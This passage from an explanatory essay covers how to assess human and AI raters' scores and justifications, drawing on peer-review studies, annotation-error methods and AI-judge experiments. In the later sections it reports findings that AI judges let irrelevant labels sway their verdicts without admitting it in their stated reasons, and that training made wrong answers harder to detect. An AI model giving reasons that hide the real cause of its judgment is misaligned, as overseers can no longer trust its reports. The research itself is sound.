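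Splitting a review into claims is tedious, but a language model can probably do it. *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.2 to turn reviews into lists of separate points. Two people compared 30 of the lists with the original reviews and found nothing invented or left out.

### Anchoring and blinding

*Anchoring* is the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees. Suppose the assessor would have given the housing critique 0.5 without seeing the original rating of 0.8. If they see that rating first, they may settle on 0.65, and the 0.8 will look like an overestimate of 0.15 instead of 0.3.

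Judging the item first avoids this, but the assessor then has their own score to defend and may treat any difference from it as the rater's mistake. Writing down a range of acceptable scores, such as 0.3 to 0.7, is probably safer than committing to a single number.

*Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reviewers anchor, or stick too closely to their own first scores. One group reviewed a flawed version of a paper, then saw a corrected version and could revise their scores. Another group saw only the corrected version. If reviewers anchor, the first group's revised scores should be lower than the second group's. The trial found no significant evidence of this. *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the first argument in a discussion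 between reviewers has too much influence on the other reviewers, and found no evidence that it does.

Both results are reassuring about experts who have already read the item and formed an opinion. Neither trial tested assessors who see a rating before reading the item, so step 2 still seems a sensible precaution.

*Blinding* means hiding information that might sway the assessor. The rater's name and the other assessor's scores are easy to hide, but the rater's reasons are harder to disguise. Describing a critique as "devastating" reveals the score, and an assessor may recognise an AI judge by its style. Blinding also can't remove the assessor's own opinions, such as a low regard for appeals to free choice.

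It can be hard to tell whether blinding has helped. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a survey of randomised trials at biomedical journals, reports that hiding authors' names from reviewers did not change the rejection rate. The names may still have mattered, because if reviewers had been favouring famous authors and marking down unknown ones to the same extent, hiding the names would have changed which papers were rejected but not how many.

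### Reviews of reviews at NeurIPS 2022

Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, ran a very large test of second-order review at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They recruited 7,740 volunteers, who made 24,638 evaluations of 9,870 reviews:

- 3,429 authors evaluated reviews of their own papers.
- 2,395 reviewers evaluated other people's reviews of a paper they had also reviewed.
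- 493 meta-reviewers, who each oversee the reviewing of many papers, evaluated the reviews of one of them.
- 1,423 outsiders with relevant expertise evaluated reviews of a paper they had not handled.

Each evaluator had both the paper and the review. They scored the review from 1 (such as a generic review that would fit any paper) to 7 (such as an excellent review that helps the authors improve the paper substantially). They also said how far they agreed that the review showed understanding of the paper, covered the required aspects, supported its judgments and gave constructive feedback. The scores had no consequences, so evaluators may have taken less care than they would when deciding on an award.

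#### Padding

For a randomised trial, Goldberg and colleagues lengthened ten reviews from an average of 268 words to 755 without adding anything useful. They repeated the summary in other sections, copied in parts of the paper's abstract, and restated in words the reviewer's answers to multiple-choice questions. Each of 458 outsiders then evaluated one review, in either its original or padded form.

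The original reviews scored 3.73 on average and the padded ones 4.29. If you picked one score at random for each version of the same review, the padded version would win 64% of the time, counting ties as half a win.

The largest gain was for coverage, at 0.83 points on a five-point scale. This gain is fairly easy to justify, because evaluators were scoring whether the review commented on the paper's soundness, presentation and contribution. The padded versions discussed ratings like these in full sentences, while the originals had only ticked boxes. The gains for understanding (0.25 points) and for supporting judgments (0.31) are harder to justify, since anyone can copy an abstract without understanding it.

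People who know a paper well may be less impressed by padding in a review of it. The trial couldn't include the papers' own reviewers and authors, because they had already seen the original reviews.

#### Authors

Authors preferred reviews that recommended accepting their papers. To check whether this was because those reviews were better, Goldberg and colleagues compared 418 pairs of evaluations. In each pair, an author had evaluated two reviews of their own paper, one recommending acceptance and the other rejection. The two reviews were similar in length, and people other than the authors had given them average scores within a point of each other. The authors scored the favourable review 1.41 points higher on average.

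Some of these authors may have been right, since they know their papers best and a reviewer who misunderstands a paper is probably more likely to reject it. But to explain a gap of 1.4 points, authors would have to notice a great many misunderstandings that everyone else missed, and no other group of evaluators strongly preferred favourable reviews.

So the critic who complained about the score of 0.2 should not assess it. The critic can still point out a sentence that the rater misread, because the assessor can check that without trusting the critic.

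#### Disagreement and severity

Goldberg and colleagues also compared pairs of evaluators who had scored the same two reviews. The evaluators disagreed about which review was better 28% to 32% of the time, depending on the criterion. Random scores would give 50%. These figures leave out ties, which made up 29% of the comparisons of overall scores. By the same measure, NeurIPS 2016 reviewers disagreed about which paper was better 25% to 30% of the time.

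Some of the disagreement came from how evaluators weighed the criteria. Goldberg and colleagues found the single rule that best converted the four criterion scores into an overall score. The evaluators' overall scores differed from the scores this rule gave by about 0.45 points on average. The figure for paper reviews at the same conference was 0.40, after adjusting for the longer scale.

To estimate severity, they used a model like the one behind the intraclass correlation, which splits each score into the quality of the review, the evaluator's leniency and a leftover. The quality of reviews had a variance of 0.581. Relative to that, leniency had a variance of 0.46 for meta-reviewers and 0.78 for authors, and the leftover had a variance of 1.47. A similar analysis of papers at NeurIPS 2014 gave relative variances of 0.19 for leniency and 1.01 for the leftover. Converted into shares of the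 total variation in scores, these estimates are:

| Source of variation | Meta-reviewers scoring reviews | Authors scoring reviews | Reviewers scoring papers, 2014 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quality | 34% | 31% | 45% |
| Leniency or severity | 16% | 24% | 9% |
| Leftover | 50% | 45% | 46% |

A meta-reviewer's score is therefore a less reliable measure of a review than a reviewer's score is of a paper. Averaging scores helps, but reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take about eight meta-reviewers per review, compared with five reviewers per paper.

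Even 34% is a high estimate, because the model counts anything evaluators have in common as quality, including a shared liking for length. Padding a review adds 0.56 points, about three-quarters of the model's standard deviation for quality (0.76 points). That is enough to lift an average review above roughly three-quarters of the others.

#### The regress in practice

These results illustrate the regress problem. If a conference doubts its reviewers and appoints assessors to score their reviews, the assessors' scores are at least as noisy as the reviewers' were. The conference then has just as much reason to doubt the assessors and appoint people to score them, and those people would probably be swayed by padding too.

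The padding trial avoided the regress because Goldberg and colleagues only had to make sure that the extra words added nothing, without deciding which reviews were good. A conference could test its own assessors in the same way. Noisy second-order ratings can still be informative. Callaham found that editors' ratings of reviewers predicted who would spot planted flaws.

### Scientists judging single criticisms

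Kim and colleagues asked narrower questions. Their 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 separate criticisms from reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from up to three of the journals' human reviewers per paper and from three AI reviewers: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The AI reviewers read the same manuscripts as the humans, and could search the web and inspect any code that came with the paper. Each AI reviewer could make at most five criticisms per paper.

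The scientists answered up to three questions about each criticism:

1. *Correctness.* Is the main point correct and clearly stated? If there was any slight doubt, they were to answer "not correct" and stop.
2. *Significance.* Is the point significant, marginally significant (a typo, for example) or not significant? If it was not significant, they stopped.
3. *Evidence.* Does the criticism give enough evidence or reasoning to support its main point?

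This *cascade* avoids meaningless questions, since a criticism of an error that doesn't exist can't be important. But if two scientists disagree about correctness, we can't tell whether they would have agreed on the remaining questions.

#### How far the scientists agreed

For 27 of the papers, a second scientist independently judged all 908 criticisms. The numbers fall from row to row because the later questions cover only criticisms that both scientists had accepted on the earlier ones.

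| Question | Criticisms | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness | 908 | 85.8% | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| Significance | 743 | 59.9% | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Evidence | 583 | 88.0% | 0.12 | 0.86 |

Kim and colleagues rely on AC1 because kappa drops when one label dominates. But the rare label matters here, because the purpose of checking correctness is to find the criticisms that are wrong. Both scientists called 743 criticisms correct and 36 incorrect, and they split on the other 129. When one scientist called a criticism incorrect, the other agreed only 36% of the time. An assessor who marked every criticism correct without reading it would have agreed with the scientists 89% of the time on average, more often than they agreed with each other.

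The low agreement about correctness came mostly from the human reviews, where kappa was 0.12, compared with 0.47 for the AI reviews. Both scientists rejected about 11 of the 568 human criticisms and about 25 of the 340 AI ones, as estimated from those kappas. The AI reviewers had to state a main point and quote evidence for it, which probably made their mistakes easier to identify. Human reviewers sometimes just asked whether the authors would recommend another method, and it isn't clear what would make such a question incorrect.

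The scientists also had no training or practice session. Some of the disagreement may come from different ideas of what counts as "slight doubt".

#### Human and AI reviewers compared

After judging the criticisms, each scientist picked the best and worst human reviewer of the paper. The table compares these two with the AI reviewers. Significance is scored from 0 to 2, and the last column gives the share of criticisms that were correct, fully significant and well supported.

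| Reviewer | Correct | Significance | Enough evidence | All three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human, but their correct criticisms were more often important. On the combined measure, GPT-5.2 did significantly better than the best human, and the other two AI reviewers did not differ significantly from the best human.

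The low kappas don't overturn this comparison. If scientists make random mistakes regardless of who wrote a criticism, the mistakes shrink the measured differences between reviewers rather than create them. For example, if they mislabelled 10% of correct criticisms and 10% of incorrect ones, a true gap of 10 points would look like a gap of 8. It also isn't a serious problem if some scientists judge more harshly than others, because each scientist judged both the human and the AI reviews of a paper.

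The double ratings strengthen the evidence that the AI reviews contained more mistakes. When each verdict is counted separately, the scientists rejected about 13% of the AI criticisms and 10% of the human ones. Both scientists rejected 7% of the AI criticisms and 2% of the human ones. Mistakes that experts agree on therefore seem to have been much more common in the AI reviews.

Biases that the scientists share are a bigger worry. The forms told them which reviews came from AI. The AI criticisms also had headings, quotations and several sentences of comment on each quotation, while a human criticism was a single paragraph. Padding made reviews look better supported at NeurIPS, and the AI format may have done the same here, a risk that Goldberg and colleagues warn about in comparisons of human and AI reviews. Scientists who distrust AI may instead have marked its criticisms down. Agreement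 statistics can't detect either bias, because both scientists saw the same labels and format.

The combined measure also favours short reviews, because it is a percentage and the AI reviewers could select their five strongest points. The scientists gave top marks on all three questions 544 times to criticisms by the best human reviewers, but only 259 times to criticisms by GPT-5.2. When they compared whole reviews, they judged GPT-5.2's to be at least as good as the best human's in 48.6% of cases and preferred the human's in the rest. Kim and colleagues think these judgments match the combined measure. Both rank the AI reviewers similarly, with GPT-5.2 first, but the whole-review judgments don't support the claim that GPT-5.2 beat the best human.

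Low agreement matters most for verdicts on individual criticisms. If one scientist says a reviewer made a mistake, the reviewer has good reason to ask for a second opinion.

#### AI models as assessors

Kim and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judge the 908 criticisms. The models agreed with the scientists about as often as the scientists agreed with each other. The models agreed with one another on significance 85% to 89% of the time, but with the scientists only 54% to 65%. They seem to share a standard that differs from the scientists', and we can't tell from the data which is better.

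Where the two scientists agreed on whether a criticism was correct, GPT-5.4 rejected 23 of the 36 incorrect criticisms, but also 41 of the 743 correct ones. Most of those 41 mistakes happened because the paper addressed part of the criticism and GPT-5.4 treated that as a full answer. For example, one reviewer asked for sample sizes to be reported in a consistent place. GPT-5.4 rejected this criticism because the paper usually reported them, but both scientists thought the reviewer was right.

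### Is it worth asking assessors who disagree?

The main argument for second-order review is that an assessor can read a rater's reasons as well as the score, and some reasons are easy to check. This matters if assessors disagree about as much as raters do, because a review might otherwise add only one more opinion.

Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a paper on air pollution in China for ignoring a known bias in climate models. The scientist assessing this criticism replied that the paper corrects for the bias, and gave the line numbers. Anyone can check those lines, so the scientist's general reliability hardly matters. Citing evidence that readers can check is one way to avoid needing another expert to assess the assessor.

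Other reasons still depend on trust. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle-physics paper for leaving out details that outsiders would need to reproduce the analysis. The scientist agreed that the details were missing but called the criticism irrelevant, because the physics laboratory CERN keeps such material internal and doesn't expect authors to publish it. A reader has to take the scientist's word that this is the custom. Another physicist might agree that the custom exists but think it's a bad one.

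Comparing reviewers with each other would not have helped much with criticisms like these. Kim and colleagues estimate that only about 26% of one human reviewer's criticisms had a counterpart in another human's review of the same paper. Someone therefore has to check most criticisms directly, because no other human reviewer has confirmed or contradicted them.

Asking separate questions also shows what assessors disagree about. In the double ratings, the scientists disagreed about the correctness of 129 criticisms and the significance of 298. If two philosophers give only scores of 0.2 and 0.8, a reader can't tell whether they disagree about what the argument is or about how much a flaw matters. If they answer those questions separately, they can look up the answer to the first and concentrate on the second.

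The objection is much stronger against second-order reviews that produce only an overall score. If an assessor rates a review from 1 to 7, that rating is about as noisy as the score in dispute, and padding the review can inflate the rating.

### Questions that assessors answer consistently

Kuznetsov and colleagues studied whether the quality of peer reviews had declined, and needed human ratings to check their automatic measures. Two experts first used an existing guideline to rate 30 reviews on twelve aspects and on overall quality. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.46 for overall quality. Kuznetsov and colleagues report an average alpha of 0.18 for the individual aspects, but the true average is about zero, apparently because they ignored the minus signs on six of the twelve values.

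Fairness had the lowest alpha of any aspect, at −0.32, which fits the warning in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* that a review's fairness is difficult and perhaps impossible to evaluate. The values are rough because there were only 30 reviews, and some may be low because the reviews hardly differed on an aspect such as politeness.

Kuznetsov and colleagues then wrote new guidelines with six aspects and worked examples. For example, an assessor judges whether a comment is "actionable" by asking whether it states what the authors should do and whether they would know how to do it. Three raters reached an alpha of 0.62 on how much of the paper a review discusses, 0.53 on whether its comments are actionable, and 0.49 on whether they identify a specific part of the paper and what is wrong with it. On the other three aspects, more than 90% of the labels had the same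 value, so neither alpha nor the raw agreement score of 0.97 is very informative.

The improvement is probably smaller than it looks. Two of the raters wrote the guidelines and refined them by discussing the same 30 reviews on which they measured agreement. The third received training and practised on three reviews before rating the 30. The new guidelines are also easier to apply because raters no longer judge whether a review is factually right. A comment that points to the correct table but misreads it can still get full marks for being specific.

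*ReviewScore* (2025) examined factual accuracy. Annotators judged single points in reviews of machine-learning papers, deciding whether the paper already answered a reviewer's question or whether a stated weakness rested on a false premise. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.489 overall, highest for questions, lower for arguments and lowest for bare claims. Annotators can judge a question by searching the paper for the answer, but a bare claim gives them no reasoning to check.

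Assessors can also agree well on overall scores. In *TADDLE* (2026), a study of flawed reviews by language models, two annotators scored 90 reviews on a five-point scale, and their scores were within one point 96.7% of the time. Weighted kappa was 0.73, or 0.56 with a stricter penalty for near misses. The reviews covered only ten papers, which probably made agreement easier because the annotators could compare nine reviews of each paper.

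These studies use different statistics, so only large differences between their results are meaningful. Assessors seem to be most consistent on questions they can answer by pointing to the text, such as whether the paper already answers a question, which part of it a comment is about, or what the comment asks the authors to change. They are much less consistent about how important a point is or whether a review is fair. Kim and colleagues' question about correctness should have been one of the easier ones, but it combined whether the criticism was true with whether it was clear, and a slight doubt about either was enough to reject the criticism.

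Before asking whether 0.2 was fair, an assessor of the housing ratings would therefore do well to ask whether the argument includes any acknowledgment that relocation overrides people's choices, and whether the critic gives any reason for putting choice first. Two assessors would probably agree on the answers, though they might still disagree about how much those answers should affect the score.

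## Reading the justifications: separating mistakes from legitimate differences

The claims in a rater's justification can all be accurate and still not support the score. After checking the claims against the item, an assessor therefore also has to check whether they support the score. This often means comparing justifications from two raters, or from one rater on two items.

### Four kinds of inconsistency

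*The reasons don't support the score.* A teacher gives an essay 4 out of 10 and writes that it has a clear thesis, well-chosen evidence and a few spelling mistakes. The rubric allots one point to spelling, so the mistakes explain at most one of the six lost points. The teacher either has an unstated reason or has made a slip, and the assessor should ask which. The essay may still deserve a 4, but nobody can tell from this justification.

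Suppose two philosophers both write that a critique names a serious problem but gives no support for it, and one scores it 0.2 while the other scores it 0.8. They agree about the critique but disagree about what the scale rewards, so rereading the critique won't help. If the rubric caps unsupported objections at 0.3, the 0.8 is an error. If the rubric doesn't cover them, both scores are defensible, and it needs a sentence on how to score such objections.

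*Two raters give the same score for incompatible reasons.* One referee gives a paper 3 out of 10 because its main theorem is already well known, and another gives it 3 because the theorem is false. An agreement statistic counts this as a perfect match, but at most one of the referees can be right. The assessor should treat neither score as confirmed until someone has checked the theorem. If it is both true and new, both reasons are wrong and neither score is justified. If one referee had instead complained about a small sample and the other about leading questions, both could be right, in which case the paper would be worse than either of them thought.

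*A rater applies a standard to one item but not to the next.* An AI judge marks down an answer about a drug's side effects because it cites no source, then gives full marks to an unsourced answer about the drug's dose. The assessor should first look for a relevant difference between the items. For example, an answer that only adds up numbers wouldn't need a source. These two answers don't differ in that way, so at least one score is wrong, though it could be either. The assessor should then read more of the judge's ratings. A judge that applies the standard at random is unreliable, and one that applies it only to one company's models is biased.

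Many disputed ratings have none of these problems. Each rater gives a coherent reason for their score, and the assessor still has to work out whether one of them made a mistake. One option is to wait a while and ask the raters.

### Asking raters to judge their own reasons

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) developed a way to do this in *VariErr NLI*, whose name is short for "variation versus error". Annotators read a short passage and a statement, and decided whether the passage makes the statement true ("entailment"), makes it false ("contradiction") or does neither ("neutral"). There were two rounds:

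1. Four annotators worked separately through 500 items, choosing one or more labels for each and writing a sentence to explain each choice. This produced 1,933 labels with explanations.
2. At least a month later, the same four saw everyone's labels and explanations without names, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. They judged their own along with everyone else's, which produced 7,732 judgments.

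A label counts as an error if none of the annotators who chose it still accepts their own explanation for it. If more than one label remains for an item, the researchers treat the difference as legitimate variation. This is close to defining an error as a rating that the rater would withdraw, except that these annotators actually had the chance to do so.

One passage says that certain people made little effort to convert the inhabitants of Asia to Christianity, despite the Jesuits' presence there. The statement says that the Jesuits' presence helped to convert them. All four annotators chose "contradiction", but one also chose "entailment", explaining that "the speaker does not understand". This explanation has nothing to do with the passage and was probably meant for another item. All four annotators, including the person who wrote it, rejected it in the second round.

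In a harder case, a passage says newspaper inserts can cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the statement says they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose "neutral" because the passage gives no maximum price. Another chose "contradiction" because the passage says 5 or 6 cents, not $5. That annotator later rejected this explanation, but two of the other three accepted it. The method still counts it as an error because it considers only the opinion of the annotator who wrote it.

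| | All labels | Labels whose authors still accepted their explanation | Labels whose explanation at least two colleagues accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labels with explanations | 1,933 | 1,712 | 1,601 |
| Different labels per item | 1.76 | 1.50 | 1.28 |
| Agreement (alpha) | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

There were initially 878 labels, counting each label once per item, and 129 (15%) were errors. (The paper also describes 188 of the 500 items as errors, but that figure must include items where an annotator rejected an explanation but the label remained.) Much of the disagreement remained after the errors were removed, which suggests that this remaining disagreement was legitimate.

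The rise in agreement to 0.69 isn't good evidence that the method works, because throwing out labels that most annotators reject is bound to raise agreement. The rise to 0.50 is more informative, but the annotators had read each other's explanations by then. Someone who saw four explanations for "contradiction" and only their own for "entailment" may have followed the majority without spotting a mistake.

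The method also relies on people admitting mistakes. Annotators or their colleagues rejected 153 explanations for "neutral", and in 92 of these cases only the colleagues did. The annotators who wrote those 92 explanations may have had a point that the others missed, or they may have been stubborn.

Reading explanations was somewhat better than counting votes for finding the errors. The researchers ranked labels by how few approvals their explanations received from the annotators' colleagues, and 47 of the 100 most suspicious labels were errors. Ranking by how few of the four annotators had chosen the label found 42, and ranking by the votes of 100 crowd workers found 35. Picking 100 labels at random would find about 15. GPT-4, a model from 2023, found 46 by judging the explanations.

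*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the data to find the sources of disagreement. Whether annotators rejected their own explanations depended heavily on the annotator and hardly at all on the item. The estimates imply that a typical annotator would reject 7% of their own explanations, while annotators one standard deviation below and above would reject 2% and 21%. These figures are rough because there were only four annotators, but they suggest that a project's error count depends a lot on how self-critical its raters are.

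Chew and colleagues then modelled who accepted whose explanations. Acceptance varied most with the strictness of the person judging (variance 1.16) and with the item (0.94). It varied less with the particular pairing of writer and judge (0.23), and hardly at all with who wrote the explanation (0.02). The researchers conclude that the task is better described as one where each annotator has their own valid truth than as one where everyone is aiming at the same truth.

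The evidence for several valid outlooks seems thin. The largest source of variation is strictness, and a strict judge needn't have a different view of the truth. It would be better evidence if certain people consistently accepted each other's reasoning, but that effect is only a quarter as large as the differences between items. Part of it may also come from people accepting their own explanations, since the 16 pairings include each annotator with themselves. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that such patterns can't prove there are several truths, because two raters may agree only because they take the same shortcut.

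### Three psychiatrists and their standards

If two raters both stand by their scores, an assessor can interview them. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) interviewed three certified psychiatrists who had rated AI answers about mental health. The researchers wrote 90 messages that a troubled user might send and collected answers to each from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. After a 90-minute training session, the psychiatrists independently scored the 360 answers from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as empathy, correctness and likelihood of harm. They did not know which model had written which answer.

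Agreement was very low. The intraclass correlation for a single rater was between 0.087 and 0.295 depending on the factor, below the paper's 0.40 cutoff for poor agreement. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the range only to between 0.22 and 0.56. The paper's figures show slightly more disagreement about answers that might reinforce hallucinations than about suicide and self-harm, although the abstract states that disagreement was greatest about suicide and self-harm. The differences between topics were small. Scores differed from each other by an average of 0.60 points for suicidal thoughts and 0.46 for attention-deficit disorder.

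Interviews of 45 to 60 minutes each revealed three outlooks. Expert A first considered whether an answer could hurt someone, and was lenient if it couldn't. Expert B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and counted a safe but cold answer as a failure. Expert C emphasised cultural context and how little an AI system knows about the user's circumstances.

These outlooks best explain the scores for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", the factor with the lowest agreement. Expert C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, while Expert A used 3, 4 and 5. C explained in the interview that to score high, an answer had to remind users explicitly that it came from an AI and not a professional. For A, it was enough that the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. The two experts had different rules for the same factor, and neither had misread the answers.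 Without the interviews, C's 2s would have looked like carelessness.

Krippendorff's alpha for this factor was negative (−0.20) mainly because the raters used different parts of the scale. Jafari and colleagues take it to mean that some raters systematically scored low when others scored high, but A and C don't show that pattern. C gave a 2 to 92% of all answers and to 96% of the answers that A scored 4, so C's scores barely depended on A's.

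There is also a problem with the harm scores. The rubric describes 5 as the best score on every factor, and C's averages for severity and likelihood of harm were the highest of the three, at over 4.7. The paper interprets this as C seeing the most harm, which fits its view of C as a consistently demanding rater. If C followed the rubric as described, C saw the least harm, which fits that view much less well.

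Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is principled, not measurement error, and that more discussion would not resolve it. This conclusion is too strong for most of the factors. Each psychiatrist rated each answer only once, so nobody knows how much their ratings would have changed if they had rated the same answers again. There were also only three raters, each with a different outlook, so we can't separate the effect of an outlook from everything else about the person who holds it.

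Even on boundaries, one more sentence in the rubric specifying whether a 4 requires an explicit disclaimer could probably have produced agreement. But the researchers are right that somebody would have to choose that rule, and that the choice is about what AI systems should do, not how to read the answers.

They recommend asking experts to state their outlook before they start rating. This would make the explanation easier to test, because experts who describe their outlook after 360 ratings may partly construct it to fit those ratings.

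### Comparing stated priorities with actual ones

*Policy capturing* tests whether raters follow the priorities they state. The assessor records some features of many items and uses regression to find the weights that best predict the rater's scores. For critiques, the equation might be:

score = b₀ + b₁ × strength + b₂ × clarity + b₃ × length

Suppose a philosopher reports that the strength of the objection counts for 80% of her scores and clarity for 20%. The regression on 200 of her scores, with each feature measured in standard deviations, gives weights of 0.05 for strength, 0.03 for clarity and 0.10 for length. A one standard deviation increase in length would raise a critique's predicted score twice as much as the same increase in strength, although she reported giving length no weight.

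The assessor shouldn't conclude yet that she has a length bias. Someone had to score the strength of all 200 objections, and if they scored it badly, the regression will underestimate how much strength matters to her. If strong critiques also tend to be long, some of the effect of strength will appear as an effect of length. Policy capturing is therefore good for identifying possible biases, and an experiment with padded critiques can test whether this one is real.

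Findings about what raters value can depend heavily on how it is measured. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people first stated how important seven qualities were to them, including factuality, creativity and safety. They then rated 29,347 answers from 21 models on a scale from 1 to 100. Length, which the survey hadn't asked about, was the best predictor of their ratings. An answer one standard deviation longer than others to the same question scored 5.6 points higher, other things being equal. Phrases expressing caution, the researchers' measure of safety, made almost no difference.

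People who said that a quality mattered more to them did not, on average, give more weight to the textual measure of that quality. The measures were crude, so this may not reflect poor self-knowledge. Factuality, for instance, was a count of numbers and capitalised words. When the researchers measured each quality by how other participants had perceived the model that wrote the answer, stated priorities did match the ratings. People who cared more about creativity, for example, tended to favour models that others found creative.

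Concrete statements were also more informative than abstract ones. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less weight to length in later ones. An assessor will probably learn more by asking a rater "Would you have scored this higher if it were half as long?" than by asking how much they value concision.

Policy capturing needs many ratings from each rater. PRISM participants typically had six conversations each, and weights estimated from two halves of a person's conversations correlated at only 0.02. AI judges can rate as many items as the assessor likes. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), weights estimated from two halves of a judge's verdicts had a reliability of 0.91 to 0.99. Different judges' weights correlated at only 0.61 on average, so the judges had stable but different priorities.

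An assessor can also compare a rater's weights with the weights that would make the ratings valid, if there is a way to find them. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) did this for people who rated forecasters' written reasoning. The raters mostly favoured the features that went with accurate forecasts, but extreme confidence, the strongest warning sign of an inaccurate forecast, had almost no effect on their ratings.

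### When the stated reason isn't the cause

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people have little direct access to the causes of their own judgments. When asked why they made a choice, people often work out what would plausibly have influenced them, so their answer is wrong if the real influence was something less obvious. In one of their studies, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings and favoured the pair on the far right, but nobody gave its position as a reason.

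Choice-blindness experiments show this more vividly. In a 2005 study, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, then secretly handed them the other photo and asked why they had chosen it. Most people didn't notice the swap and gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

Despite this serious objection, justifications can still be useful, because an assessor can treat them as arguments for the scores. Suppose a referee dislikes a paper because of its author, then looks for a flaw and finds a real one. The flaw didn't cause the low score, but it may still justify that score. A justification can therefore show that a rating is defensible, but finding bias takes a controlled test.

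In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six AI judges from 2024 and 2025 pick the better of two texts and give a reason. Each text had a made-up label, such as a date of 1950 or 2025. The researchers swapped the labels to see whether the verdict changed, and they also read the judges' reasons. They used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of creative texts.

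Labelling a factual answer as new instead of old made GPT-4o 30 percentage points more likely to choose it. For creative texts, the same change made Claude 3 Haiku 71 points more likely to choose the text. Neither model mentioned the date in any of its justifications. Some judges did mention it. Qwen3 did so in 57% of its justifications for factual answers but only 5% for creative texts, although the date shifted its verdicts by about 30 points on both.

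A date can be relevant to a factual answer, since an explanation from 1950 may be outdated. A judge that considers the date isn't necessarily making a mistake, but if it doesn't mention doing so, the assessor can't decide whether it made one. These models are also old, and newer ones may behave differently.

An irrelevant label can also change a judge's reasons without changing its verdict. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) gave AI judges pairs of summaries with true labels, false labels, meaningless badges or no labels. When the verdict stayed the same, the explanations still drifted substantially towards the label.

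Their remedy is to make the judge first write notes on each criterion, with quotations from the source, and then score from those notes alone, without changing them. This markedly reduced the effect of the labels. It stops a judge from tailoring its reasons to a score it has already given, although a judge that has seen a misleading label could still write slanted notes. Human raters could do the same on paper, and it would work best if they never saw the label.

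### Justifications that look good

Raters who know an assessor will read their justifications have an incentive to make them convincing, and language models are good at writing convincing prose. Two papers from 2026 examine whether convincing justifications indicate good judgment.

In *Articulate Intuition or Genuine Analysis?*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score the reasoning in 3,563 peer reviews of machine learning papers, without showing it the papers. It scored nine features, such as specific evidence, refutable claims and a clear chain of reasoning. The nine scores mostly rose and fell together, so they amounted to little more than one score for sounding analytical.

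Reviews written by an AI system scored 3.50 out of 5 on average, and human reviews 2.86. The researchers attribute 74% of this gap to length and venue. The exact share is doubtful, because all the AI reviews came from one website that had no human reviews, so the researchers cannot separate the effect of venue from the effect of AI authorship. But longer reviews did score higher, as they did with human evaluators at NeurIPS.

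The scores reflected more than style. For 35 papers, a model wrote one review built around a serious concern and another, similar in length and detail, that made only minor requests. The review with the serious concern scored higher for 33 of the papers. However, the reviews and their scores came from the same family of models. Nobody checked whether the serious concerns were correct, and a judge can't determine that without reading the paper. An older version of Claude put only 33% of reviews in the same category as Sonnet 4.6 did, so using a different judge could change the result.

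In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a justification helps readers tell if an answer is right. Nineteen students judged a model's answers to maths problems, some with its reasoning and some without. They were right 83.6% of the time without the reasoning and 80.9% with it. The difference is about four judgments out of 152, so it could easily be chance, but the reasoning didn't help much.

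Zhu and colleagues also had AI raters judge answers on a larger scale. Overall accuracy would be misleading here, because a rater who accepts everything does well whenever the model is usually right. They therefore split the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether a rater had judged it correctly without the justification. They averaged the raters' accuracy with the justification across the four groups:

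verifiability = (accuracy₁ + accuracy₂ + accuracy₃ + accuracy₄) / 4

A rater who accepts everything scores 0.5 on this measure. Training models to be more accurate did not reliably raise verifiability, and the most accurate models tended to have the lowest. In one model, training on judgments of which of two answers was better made wrong answers harder to catch. When shown justifications for wrong answers it had accepted without them, the rater caught 72% before this training and 60% after it.

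Zhu and colleagues suggest that the training made bad reasoning sound better. Another possibility is that better models get only the harder questions wrong, and mistakes on those are harder to spot however they are written. Both may be true. New information did help. Comparing the model's reasoning with its other attempts at the same maths problem exposed inconsistencies, and outside fact-checking helped with factual questions. Rewriting the justification in another style didn't make it easier to verify.

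A justification can persuade even when it wasn't written to do so. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), 14 AI judges rejected wrong answers about 13 percentage points less often when a plausible explanation came with them. Deliberately persuasive explanations had no more effect than plain ones. When judges saw a plausible explanation, they accepted more than a third of the wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect" without one, compared with 10% when the explanation had no content. This is another reason for assessors to judge the item before they read the rater's reasons.

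### One correct label or several?

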